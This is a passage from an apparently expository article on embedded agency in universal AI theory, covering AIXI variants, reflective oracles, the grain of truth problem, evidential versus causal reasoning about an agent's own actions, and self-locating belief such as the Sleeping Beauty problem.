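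For example, suppose a hypothesis gives probability one half to a history with utility 2 and leaves the other half unassigned, and no possible history has utility below 1. The utility is certain to be at least $b$ for every $b$ up to 1, and the guaranteed probability of this is one half for $b$ between 1 and 2. The integral is therefore $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. If the unassigned half meant death with utility 0, the value would be 1.

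The paper establishes several facts about this value:

- For utilities that can't be negative, it equals ordinary expected utility if we score each history that breaks off as though it continued in the worst possible way.
- For bounded utilities, it is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives, so an agent that maximises it is preparing for the worst case. (This follows from earlier work by Gilboa and Schmeidler.)
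- If utility is a discounted sum of rewards from a finite set that contains 0 and no negative numbers, it equals AIXI's usual value. The worst continuation then pays 0 forever, just like death.
- If the utility function is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate both the function and $\nu^\pi$ from below, then a program can also approximate the integral from below.

The last result can fail for the usual value when rewards are negative. If a program runs for a long time before printing another percept, and that percept has a negative reward, an estimate that had counted the missing output as worth 0 has to go down. The Choquet integral is already calculated from the worst continuation, so new percepts can only raise it. Wyeth and Hutter note that this doesn't directly improve the best known method of approximating AIXI.

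In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, not 0. The worst continuation after a break therefore pays 1 in every cycle, and always choosing action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\left[2^{-t} \times 2 + (1 - 2^{-t}) \times 1\right] = \frac{4}{3}$$

This is more than the safe policy's value of 1, so the Choquet agent takes the risk. A third option is normalisation, which rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one and so treats the risk as absent:

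| How the agent treats the missing probability | Always 1 | Always 2 | Always 1, after subtracting 3 | Always 2, after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, valued by the Choquet integral | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Normalised away | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

A Choquet agent values death as the worst continuation it could have had. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore never changes its ranking, since the worst continuation gets worse by the same amount. Negative rewards also never make it prefer certain death to a longer life. But its choices depend on which rewards it considers possible. Adding a reward of 0 to those it considers possible, even if the perilous environment never gives that reward, lowers the value of always choosing action 2 from 4/3 to 2/3, and the agent then chooses the safe option.

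If the interaction ends, the 4/3 includes rewards the agent will never receive, so the death reading is more accurate. It also lets designers choose a utility for each history that ends. For instance, they could make dying worse than any possible life, which a Choquet integral can't represent. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

### The Heating Up game

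Damage can also leave an agent running but change what it does. In Soares's Heating Up game, a box destroys the ten prizes inside it if the agent overheats. Soares uses the game to argue that Hutter's framework can't describe some effects of an agent's hardware.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, doesn't think this is a good example. If a machine that approximates AIXI can control which calculations it runs, it will learn how they affect its surroundings, as it would for any other action. For example, if it learns that it will stay cool with probability $p$ while working out how to crack the box, trying is worth $10p$ and taking one prize is worth 1, so it should try when $p$ is above 0.1. If it can't control its calculations, Wyeth considers the game somewhat unfair, though the machine could still learn to predict the heat from experience.

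This answers Soares if starting a calculation counts as an action, but not if the calculation is part of choosing the action. Wyeth acknowledges that the details depend on where we draw the boundary around the agent.

Wyeth suggests a harder version, in which overheating makes the hardware take actions the agent didn't choose. AIXI wouldn't learn to expect this, because it plans its actions rather than predicting them. In Samuel Alexander's simpler example, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave.

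Suppose this robot gets a reward of 0.6 per cycle in a clean room. In a radioactive room, it gets 1 for scrubbing the floor and 0 for wandering about. The robot decides to scrub in each of 100 cycles, but radiation makes it wander in 50 of them. If its history records what its body did, it contains 50 cycles of scrubbing with a reward of 1 and 50 of wandering with a reward of 0. AIXI would conclude that scrubbing always gets a reward of 1, and would keep going back to the radioactive room planning to scrub every time, even though the average reward there is 0.5.

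### Hardened AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter's remedy is a variant that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. In each cycle, it works out from its past percepts which actions AIXI would have chosen and uses these in place of the recorded ones. The cleaning robot's history then contains 100 decisions to scrub, 50 of which received a reward of 1. The robot therefore expects a reward of 0.5 from the radioactive room and stays in the clean one.

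The method works because we can treat the damage as part of the environment. Let $a$ be the action the agent chooses, $a'$ the action its body performs, and $f(a' \mid a)$ the probability that the first leads to the second. (This probability may also depend on the history.) If $\mu$ is the environment that responds to the body's actions, the chosen actions lead to percepts with probability

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \mid a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a_i)$$

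If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, so is $\mu_f$, and AIXI's hypotheses already include it. Hardened AIXI with faulty hardware in $\mu$ chooses the same actions after the same percepts as ordinary AIXI would in $\mu_f$, so the two earn the same expected reward.

This also strengthens the training reply to the anvil argument. Engineers could interfere with the machine's chips in small, reversible ways and let it see that its body doesn't do what it chose. Simple hypotheses that explain these faults by the physics of the chips would also predict that an anvil would cause permanent faults. The machine could then learn to avoid the anvil without dropping it first, and without a separate punishment for each danger.

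Hardened AIXI still has no hypothesis in which its choices come from the chips, and it treats damage as something that happens to its actions after it has chosen them. It also has to recalculate its past choices correctly, which a robot can do after leaving the radioactive room but perhaps not while its memory is still faulty. A good model of the danger doesn't make an agent want to survive. If all its rewards are negative and it expects the anvil to end its percepts, hardened AIXI will drop the anvil on purpose.

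## Can an agent's hypotheses predict the agent itself?

An agent can foresee damage to the chips that compute its choices only if its hypotheses include those chips and their calculations as part of the world. Each such hypothesis must describe an agent that is weighing a huge number of hypotheses, including that hypothesis itself.

### A predictor that rules itself out

Soares uses a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction to show the difficulty. It considers only programs below a certain length that run for at most $t$ steps between observations. Suppose there are a million such programs and $t$ is 1,000. Running them all could take the predictor a billion steps per observation. A program that simulates the world with the predictor in it must carry out those steps too, so it exceeds the limit. The predictor therefore gives its own existence a probability of zero. Raising $t$ doesn't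 help, because the predictor then takes longer as well.

This does no harm if the predictor's calculations don't affect what it observes. If a lamp blinks once a second, a program that describes only the blinking, and not the robot, will predict the sensor's readings perfectly. But if the readings depend on what the robot computes, for example because a robot next door is trying to guess which button the first robot will press, there may be no program within the limit that predicts them correctly.

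AIXI has no time limit, but it faces a similar problem because its hypotheses are computable and it isn't. Two AIXI agents in the same building would each lack a correct hypothesis about the other.

### Why the missing hypothesis matters

Solomonoff's convergence guarantee requires the true process to be among the agent's hypotheses. This condition, called realizability or, in game theory, having a "grain of truth", fails here. For a Cartesian agent, the true process is the environment, which stays the same whatever the agent believes. For an embedded agent, it also includes the agent's own policy. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this policy depends on the agent's prior and planning method, so changing either one also changes the process the agent has to predict.

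This makes it hard to repair a hypothesis class by adding the missing hypotheses. Suppose two robots play a game repeatedly, and each has a list of policies the other might follow. Robot 1 works out its best policy and finds that it isn't on robot 2's list, so we add it. But robot 2 now has different beliefs, so its own best policy may change to one that isn't on robot 1's list. We need lists that already contain the best response to any beliefs about the policies on them.

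Some short lists have this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3/4 if they cooperate and 1/4 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each policy on the list cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these policies it faces, its best response is also on the list. But if we add "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be on the list.

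### Reflective oracles

A much larger class must include programs that predict themselves, and some of these seem impossible to predict. If a robot asks a perfect predictor whether it will press the button, and then does the opposite of what the predictor says, neither "yes" nor "no" can be right.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2015. They gave every program access to the same reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Each question is whether the probability that a program $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ is greater than a threshold $p$. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

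Suppose the contrary robot asks whether its probability of pressing is greater than one half, and the oracle answers "yes" with probability $y$. The robot presses only after a "no", so it presses with probability $1-y$. If $y$ were less than one half, the robot would be more likely than not to press, so the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, which contradicts $y < 1/2$. If $y$ were more than one half, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time, again a contradiction. If $y = 1/2$, the robot presses with probability exactly one half, the threshold it asked about, so the oracle may answer at random. The oracle's answers are then consistent, though the robot still can't find out in advance what it will do.

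The same thing happens when two agents try to outguess each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A player that could predict the other's choice with certainty would always win. With a reflective oracle, each can predict only that the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails. Neither then has a reason to prefer one side, and the oracle's random answers can determine which side each chooses.

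An agent can find a program's output probability to any precision without running the program. It first asks whether the probability is above one half, then above one quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range this way. Ten questions narrow the range to a width of 1/1,024. The agent can therefore predict a program that needs as much computation as the agent itself, which the time-limited predictor could not do.

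The agent can also use the oracle to choose an action. If the left and right buttons have values $V_L$ and $V_R$ between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability $(1 + V_L - V_R)/2$ and asks the oracle whether this probability is more than one half. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the answer is "yes" and the agent presses the left button. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random. The agent's whole policy is then a program with access to the oracle, like the programs it uses as hypotheses.

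In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that such programs give a class of policies with a grain of truth. The class contains every computable policy and the best policies for agents whose beliefs range over the class.

The oracle must also handle programs that may never output anything. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle picks a number $q$ between 0.5 and 0.8 and answers as though the probability of a 1 were $q$. This divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs, which is another way of treating semimeasure loss. Any split satisfies the definition, so different oracles can lead to different predictions.

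### What limit-computability adds

No ordinary program can answer every question the way a reflective oracle would. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on each of the oracle's answer probabilities, although we never know how close the latest guess is.

Their program builds the oracle in stages. At each stage it considers one more question, allows more precise answer probabilities, and runs the programs in the questions for one more step. If the answers so far contradict what those programs do, it goes back and tries others. Each stage has only finitely many possible answers, so the program goes back to any given stage only finitely often, and its choice there eventually stops changing.

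This is surprising because the oracle seems to reveal what any program will do. If a device could tell us whether any program halts, we could use it to compute the limit-computable oracle's answer probabilities and then write a program that reliably contradicts one of them. Reflective oracles therefore can't solve the halting problem, and their random answers remove just enough information to prevent them from doing so.

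It also means we can approximate agents that use such an oracle. AIXI isn't limit-computable when it plans over an infinite future, but versions that come within any fixed margin of the best value are. The approximation may still be far too slow to use.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues find it harder to justify the assumption that all the agents use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. Two agents with different oracles could each lack a correct hypothesis about the other. The assumption is more reasonable for an agent predicting itself, since it can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its surroundings. Its predictions should still converge if the real environment uses no oracle.

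### Joint AIXI

We can also give AIXI hypotheses about its own actions without an oracle, by applying Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, actions included. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ then generates the actions as well as the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

Let $w_i$ be the starting weight of $\nu_i$, so that a history $h$ has probability $\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h)$. To find the probability of percept $e$ after action $a$, we divide the probability of $hae$ by the probability of $ha$. This gives

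$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}\; \nu_i(e \mid ha)$$

The fraction is the weight of $\nu_i$ once the agent has taken action $a$. It is larger for hypotheses that assigned a higher probability to $a$. In AIXI, the corresponding weight depends only on how well a hypothesis predicted past percepts.

Suppose the lamp robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the factory that built it and its button. If the factory is good, the robot presses the button with probability 0.9, and a press lights the lamp with probability 0.9. If the factory is bad, both probabilities are 0.1. Under either hypothesis, if the robot waits, someone else will light the lamp with probability 0.6.

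AIXI would calculate that pressing lights the lamp with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it would wait. Joint AIXI would treat pressing as evidence of a good factory, raising that hypothesis's weight to 0.9. It would then calculate that pressing lights the lamp with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it would press.

Joint AIXI has hypotheses about what it will do, but none of them is correct because Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what Joint AIXI can learn about its environment if an adversary chooses the actions.

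In their simple example, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it chose. They show that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never fully learns this rule. At infinitely many steps, the mixture gives the correct reward a probability below some fixed number less than 1, so the probability it gives to the whole series of rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's probability for the same series never falls below the starting weight it gives to the rule that the reward copies the action.

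If we rescale joint AIXI's probabilities at each step so that they add up to one, it does learn any deterministic environment that never stops producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. The probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1.

In the copying environment, the rescaled probability of the correct reward approaches 1, so the probability of the wrong reward must become negligible compared with that of the correct one. The original mixture's shortfall must therefore be missing probability. If we interpret missing probability as death, joint AIXI learns not to expect the wrong reward but keeps expecting to die.

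Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions. The harmful sequence can't be computable, but joint AIXI's actions aren't computable either, so the agent might still produce it. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would. They also doubt that rescaling would be enough in an environment that involves chance, but they leave the question open. The positive result doesn't limit how long the agent takes to learn, whereas AIXI's mixture comes with a limit on its total loss.

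### Are an agent's own actions evidence?

Joint AIXI learns about the factory from its own decision to press, although pressing can't change where the robot was built. This follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what we should expect after learning that the agent took it. Causal decision theory treats an action as an intervention that the agent sets from outside the hypothesis, and considers only what the action would cause. If $\rho$ is the agent's mixture, evidential decision theory uses $\rho(e \mid ha)$ and causal decision theory uses $\rho(e \mid h, do(a))$, in Judea Pearl's notation. An agent that follows causal decision theory updates its beliefs about the world on its percepts but not on its actions. AIXI already does this because its actions are inputs to its hypotheses.

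Suppose the robot presses ten times and the lamp stays dark every time. If the robot treats its actions as interventions, each failure counts nine to one against the good factory, and after ten failures the odds against it are $9^{10}$ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If it treats its actions as evidence, each press also counts nine to one in favour of the good factory, which cancels the evidence from the failure. The odds are then still even after ten failures, and the robot still gives its next press a 0.82 probability of lighting the lamp.

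This argument for intervention depends on the robot having only two hypotheses, both wrong. Suppose we add a third, in which an eager robot has an unreliable button. Under this hypothesis, a press followed by darkness has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in each cycle, compared with 0.09 under each of the others. Even if the third hypothesis starts with only a thousandth of the weight of either of the others, after ten such cycles it is about 3.5 million times as probable as each of them. An agent that treats its actions as evidence therefore needs correct hypotheses about both itself and its button, while an intervening agent needs them only about the button.

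Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for treating an agent's actions as evidence. First, large models trained to predict sequences of text, or of actions and observations, estimate probabilities conditional on such evidence, and don't easily give the probabilities for interventions. Second, agents in a shared world may be alike, and an agent can then use its own choice to predict what the others will do.

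Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Suppose the robot gives probability $s$ to the other player running the same program and making the same choice. Otherwise, it expects the other player to cooperate half the time. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } \tfrac{3}{4}s + \tfrac{3}{8}(1-s) \qquad \text{defect: } \tfrac{1}{4}s + \tfrac{5}{8}(1-s)$$

Cooperating is better if $s$ is more than 1/3. If the robot treats its action as an intervention, the other player's probability of cooperating doesn't depend on what the robot does, and defecting is always better by 1/4.

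The universal prior gives more weight to worlds in which agents resemble each other. Describing two robots with different 40-bit policies takes about 80 bits, but if they share a policy, it takes 40 bits plus a short instruction to reuse it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, whichever universal Turing machine we use.

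A good account of how the agent chooses would remove some of the disagreement. Suppose the lamp robot knows that it will press only if its calculations favour pressing, and that a robot from either factory would do the same calculations. Pressing then gives it no evidence about the factory, so both rules give the lamp a probability of 0.5. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the robot's choice is informative because it comes from a calculation that the other robot may also be doing. The two theories still differ on whether the robot should act on that information.

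### Agents that predict their own choices

AIXI and joint AIXI both plan as though they will choose every later action themselves. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its later actions instead. Alongside a mixture $\xi$ of environments, it has a mixture $\zeta$ of policies that it might be following. Its current action is

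$$a_t = \arg\max_a\, Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and $\zeta$ supplies all its later actions.

If $\zeta$ initially predicts that the robot will act at random, Self-AIXI chooses the action that would be best if it acted at random afterwards. Each choice becomes part of its history, so $\zeta$ gradually comes to predict that the agent will pick the action with the highest score, and the scores begin to reflect this. The game-playing program MuZero similarly trains itself to predict the moves that its own search would select. In Catt and colleagues' tests with practical approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

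Self-AIXI's actions update only its beliefs about itself, $\zeta$, and its percepts update only its beliefs about its environment, $\xi$, so it has a model of itself but doesn't treat itself as part of the world. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth proposes self-reflective AIXI, which uses a single mixture for the whole history, as joint AIXI does, but with a reflective oracle. Like Self-AIXI, it optimises only its current action and predicts its later ones, so it can learn that radiation sometimes changes them, without the recalculation that hardened AIXI needs.

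Meulemans and colleagues also use a single mixture for their agents. One version plans its entire future, while another plans $k$ steps ahead and then relies on its predictions of itself. Besides reflective oracles, they offer the reflective universal inductor as a second way to make the agent part of its own hypotheses. The inductor is a mixture over all programs of a certain kind, each of which may consult an oracle about the inductor's predictions. Programs can ask the oracle whether, after history $h$, the inductor gives a probability above $p$ that the next bit is 1. As before, the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$.

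The inductor leaves missing probability unassigned, so it stays closer to Solomonoff's original method. But every agent that uses it must have the same prior. Before making any queries, each program must also set a limit on how many it can make before producing its next bit. This rules out exact planning over an infinite future. A reflective oracle has neither restriction.

| Agent | Are its actions evidence about the world? | What determines later actions in its plans? | Is it among its own hypotheses? |
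|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | Its own planning | No |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | Its own planning | No |
| Self-AIXI | No | Its prediction of itself | Yes, with a reflective oracle |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes | Its prediction of itself | Yes |
| The agents of Meulemans and colleagues | Yes | Its own planning, or planning for $k$ steps and then prediction | Yes, with a suitable oracle |

Wyeth argues that when both use a reflective oracle, one mixture and two differ less than they seem to. The probabilities they give to any history then differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI can learn that its actions and its environment are connected, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that they aren't. Over a long history, the evidence will outweigh the constant. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma is too short for that, so the choice of prior can still determine whether the robot cooperates.

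An agent that predicts itself well may have trouble evaluating actions it is nearly certain not to take. Suppose the robot has read its own program and is almost sure it will press the button. If its circuits work, pressing earns 0.8 and waiting would earn 1, but the chance that it waits is one in a billion. There is also a one-in-a-million chance that its circuits are faulty, in which case it will certainly wait and earn 0. If it waits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that it is faulty, so waiting has an expected value of about 0.001. The robot therefore presses, as it predicted, and never finds out that waiting would have earned more.

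The calculation is at least well defined, because a universal mixture gives every finite history some positive probability and so never requires dividing by zero. An agent that was completely certain of its action would have to divide by zero to evaluate any other action. But Wyeth leaves open what happens as learning drives the probability of an action close to zero.

### Sink or swim

An agent's doubt about its later actions can also keep it from choosing a good plan. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.8 and drowning 0.

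An agent that plans its later actions will jump and then swim, for a value of 1. Self-AIXI instead predicts what it will do in the water. If it gives swimming a probability of $s$, jumping is worth $s$, and it stays on the island unless $s$ is more than 0.8. It may therefore stay even though it would certainly choose to swim once in the water.

Experience on land can raise $s$. Suppose the agent starts with even odds between "I always choose the better of two actions" and "I choose at random". After it makes the better choice ten times, the odds are 1,024 to 1 for the first hypothesis, and $s$ is above 0.999. But a third hypothesis, "I choose well on land and sink in the water", predicts the same ten choices, so experience on land can never lower its weight relative to the first. If the agent gives it 30% of the probability, $s$ is at most 0.7, and the agent never leaves the island.

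Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's if the agent is what they call "sensible off-policy". Roughly, an action that the agent wouldn't normally take must not lead to situations where its predicted behaviour falls much further short of the best possible. Wyeth objects that this nearly assumes the conclusion, like knowing that you will swim although you have never jumped into the water. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition would hold except in some exotic cases.

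Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture for universal priors. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a computable environment and a universal Turing machine with which the agent never learns to choose the policy that is best according to its own beliefs about the environment, even though its hypotheses include the truth. The construction uses dogmatic beliefs, which, like the belief about sinking, discourage an agent from taking the actions that would prove them wrong. Realizability therefore guarantees good predictions about what the agent actually does, but not good choices.

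Planning further ahead helps. An agent that plans two steps can choose "jump" and "swim" together, so it doesn't have to predict what it will do in the water. If the crossing takes twenty strokes and it could sink before any of them, it may have to plan all twenty. Meulemans and colleagues show that if the number of planned steps grows without limit and the errors in the agent's calculations shrink to zero, its choices approach the best ones according to its own beliefs. But an agent that plans every stroke also assumes it will control every stroke. If it might lose control of its arms halfway across, the doubtful agent's reason for staying on land was good.

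Wyeth hoped to show that an agent could do without long plans if it trusted itself enough. His self-trust theorem concerns self-reflective AIXI in a deterministic environment. Suppose the agent assigns probability at least $1-\delta$ to the combination of the true environment and its own actual decision rule. The theorem was meant to show that for a small enough $\delta$, the agent's policy is as close to optimal as we like.

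Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates for actions it wouldn't take are about right, but they may be far too low. In the island example, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.999 to "I follow my rule, and it keeps me on the island" and 0.001 to "I jump and then sink". Jumping would rule out the first hypothesis and move all the probability to the second. The agent therefore values jumping at 0 and stays, as it predicted. It misses the better island even though it trusts itself almost completely.

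The opposite belief would also have been self-confirming. If the agent assigns probability 0.999 to "I follow my rule, and it makes me jump and swim", jumping is worth at least 0.999, so the agent jumps. Wyeth doesn't think the theorem is true as stated, but he suggests that "cooperative oracles" might repair it by selecting, from the many consistent reflective oracles, one that leads the agent to the better outcome. The result for growing plans doesn't supply this repair, because it replaces self-trust with planning.

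### Agents smaller than their world

Reflective oracles address Soares's objection by giving every program access to the same oracle. A robot in the building has no such oracle, only its chips. It can't predict itself by running a complete copy of its own calculations, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on.

Wyeth has come to doubt that the theory of AIXI can address this directly. An agent with unlimited computing power would have no use for a calculator or a notepad, so studying it tells us little about when to use one. He still sees a reason to study embedded agents without computational limits, because some problems, such as damage to an agent's program, arise however fast the agent thinks. But every agent in a world with limited computing power is limited too, so such a theory may not describe any agent that could exist. One response is to treat the unlimited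 agent as what real agents approach as computers improve. Wyeth warns that the result may depend on whether the agent's computing power grows faster than its environment's.

A limited agent has to reason about calculations it can't finish. Soares argued in 2015 that this requires probabilities for the results of calculations, and that no satisfactory theory of them existed. Wyeth describes two approaches. Updateless decision theory assigns such probabilities. In infra-Bayesianism, which represents some uncertainty by sets of probability distributions, researchers instead look for algorithms with provable guarantees.

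According to Wyeth, the best proposals of the first kind can outperform every polynomial-time method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But they take exponential time themselves, so they don't belong to that class. Soares's predictor had the same problem with its limit of $t$ steps.

The robot could use a rougher model of itself, such as "I press the button when the sensor reads 'dark'". This model is short, quick to run, and usually right. It is least reliable when the robot has to think hard about a choice, because it leaves out that thinking.

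## What probability should an agent give to being in each place?

An agent can know what its program will do next and still not know where it is. Suppose every room in the lamp robot's building holds a robot with the same program and the same past readings. The lamp robot has a plan of the building, a copy of the program and a list of which lamps are lit. It can work out that all the robots are about to press their buttons, but not whether it is in room 1, 2 or 3.

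### The messy shopper and the two gods

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and fixed the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) pairs this with another of Perry's cases, in which a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both hikers believe the same thing about who is being attacked, but the one under attack curls up into a ball and the other runs for help.

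David Lewis's 1979 example shows that someone can fail to know who he is without missing any ordinary fact, such as what the shopper with the torn sack was wearing in Perry's example. Two gods know every impersonal fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. A god who found out would learn something, even though he already had a complete description of the world.

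Lewis concluded that beliefs must distinguish between positions in a world as well as between worlds. A centred world is a triple $(w, i, t)$, made up of a possible world $w$, an individual $i$ in it and a time $t$. It represents "this is me, now". The gods have one possible world to consider but two centred worlds, and each god must divide his probability between them. This is self-locating uncertainty. (Perry preferred to keep ordinary propositions as the things we believe, and to distinguish the mental states through which we believe them.)

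Bayes's rule has trouble with beliefs that are true at one time and false at another, although Lewis thought that decision theory would need very little change to accommodate centred worlds. At 11:30 a professor is certain that it isn't noon. Half an hour later he should be certain that it is, but the rule never changes a probability of 0 or 1. One repair is to shift the content of the belief as time passes, so that Wednesday's probability for "it is raining today" becomes Thursday's probability for "it rained yesterday". This works if the agent knows how much time has passed, but cases in which it has lost track are harder.

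### Equal shares within a world

The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines that Dr. Evil is on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. Dr. Evil receives a letter from people he knows to be truthful. They write that they have just made a duplicate of him, who is in a replica of his base reading the same letter, and that they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now give probability one half to being the duplicate.

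The general principle is that if two centred worlds $c$ and $c'$ belong to the same possible world and the agent couldn't tell them apart from the inside, then $P(c) = P(c')$. If world $w$ contains $n(w)$ places that match everything the agent has experienced, each gets

$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{1}{n(w)}$$

The robot that shares a building with two identical robots should therefore give each of the three rooms a probability of 1/3. Under UDASSA, the probabilities would be unequal if some rooms took fewer bits to locate than others.

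Elga restricts the principle to a single possible world because the unrestricted version would absurdly require you to think it as likely that you are a brain in a vat as that you are reading this. Because of this restriction, the principle doesn't apply if the building has only one robot, which could be in any of the three rooms. "I am in room 1" and "I am in room 2" then describe different possible worlds, so the probabilities have to come from the robot's prior. The robot that wants the lamp in room 2 lit, and can light either its own lamp or the other two, should light the other two if its probability for being in room 2 is below one half.

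Elga's argument for equal shares adds an irrelevant coin. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and they also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. Al and the duplicate then wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about Al's probabilities on waking:

1. Heads has a probability of 10%.
2. Heads would still have a probability of 10% if Al learned that he was Al.
3. Heads would still have a probability of 10% if he learned "either I am Al and the coin landed heads, or I am the duplicate and it landed tails".

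The second claim implies that "Al and tails" is nine times as probable as "Al and heads", and the third implies the same of "duplicate and tails". So the two tails cases are equally probable, at 45% each. "Al and heads" then has a probability of 5%, which leaves 5% for "duplicate and heads". Al's probability of being Al is therefore 45% plus 5%, or one half.

The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a version in which Al wakes up if the coin lands heads and the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Whoever wakes is in the position that the third claim describes, and seems to have learned nothing about the coin. His memories of being Al are no evidence about the coin, because Al knew beforehand that whoever woke up would have them. This answers an opponent who might say that he should trust those memories and conclude that the coin landed heads.

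### Comparing worlds with different numbers of observers

Indifference divides each world's probability among the places the agent could be in that world, but it doesn't determine how much probability each world gets. Let $P(w)$ be the agent's probability for $w$ before it considers its own location. There are two well-known ways to get each world's probability from $P(w)$ once the agent considers its location.

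Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as though someone had picked you at random from all the observers in the actual world. You first need a reference class, which is the set of observers, or moments of observation, that you count as ones you might have been. If $w$ contains $N(w)$ members of this class, and $n(w)$ of them match your evidence $E$, then

$$P_{\text{SSA}}(w \mid E) \propto P(w)\,\frac{n(w)}{N(w)}$$

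The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for worlds with more observers. It multiplies each world's probability by $N(w)$, which cancels the denominator:

$$P_{\text{SIA}}(w \mid E) \propto P(w)\,n(w)$$

Under both rules, the agent rescales the results to add up to one, then splits each world's share equally among its $n(w)$ matching places. The second rule doesn't depend on the reference class, as long as the class includes every place that matches the evidence.

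### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known test of these rules comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000). On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking. They wake her again on Tuesday only if a fair coin lands tails. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes up, what probability should she give to heads?

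There is one waking if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. If the reference class consists of Beauty's wakings in the experiment, the two rules give

$$P_{\text{SSA}}(\text{heads}) = \frac{\frac12 \times \frac11}{\frac12 \times \frac11 + \frac12 \times \frac22} = \frac12 \qquad P_{\text{SIA}}(\text{heads}) = \frac{\frac12 \times 1}{\frac12 \times 1 + \frac12 \times 2} = \frac13$$

Philosophers call the two camps halfers and thirders. Their probabilities are:

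| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

David Lewis argued in 2001 that Beauty should give heads a probability of one half when she wakes up, because she has learned nothing relevant. She gave heads that probability on Sunday, when she was certain that she would wake up.

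Elga argues that the probability of heads is one third. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails wakings are equally probable. Suppose the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, which shouldn't affect her answer. If she learned that it was Monday, she would know that the fair coin had not been tossed yet, so she should give heads a probability of one half. This makes "heads, Monday" and "tails, Monday" equally probable too. Each of the three wakings therefore has a probability of one third.

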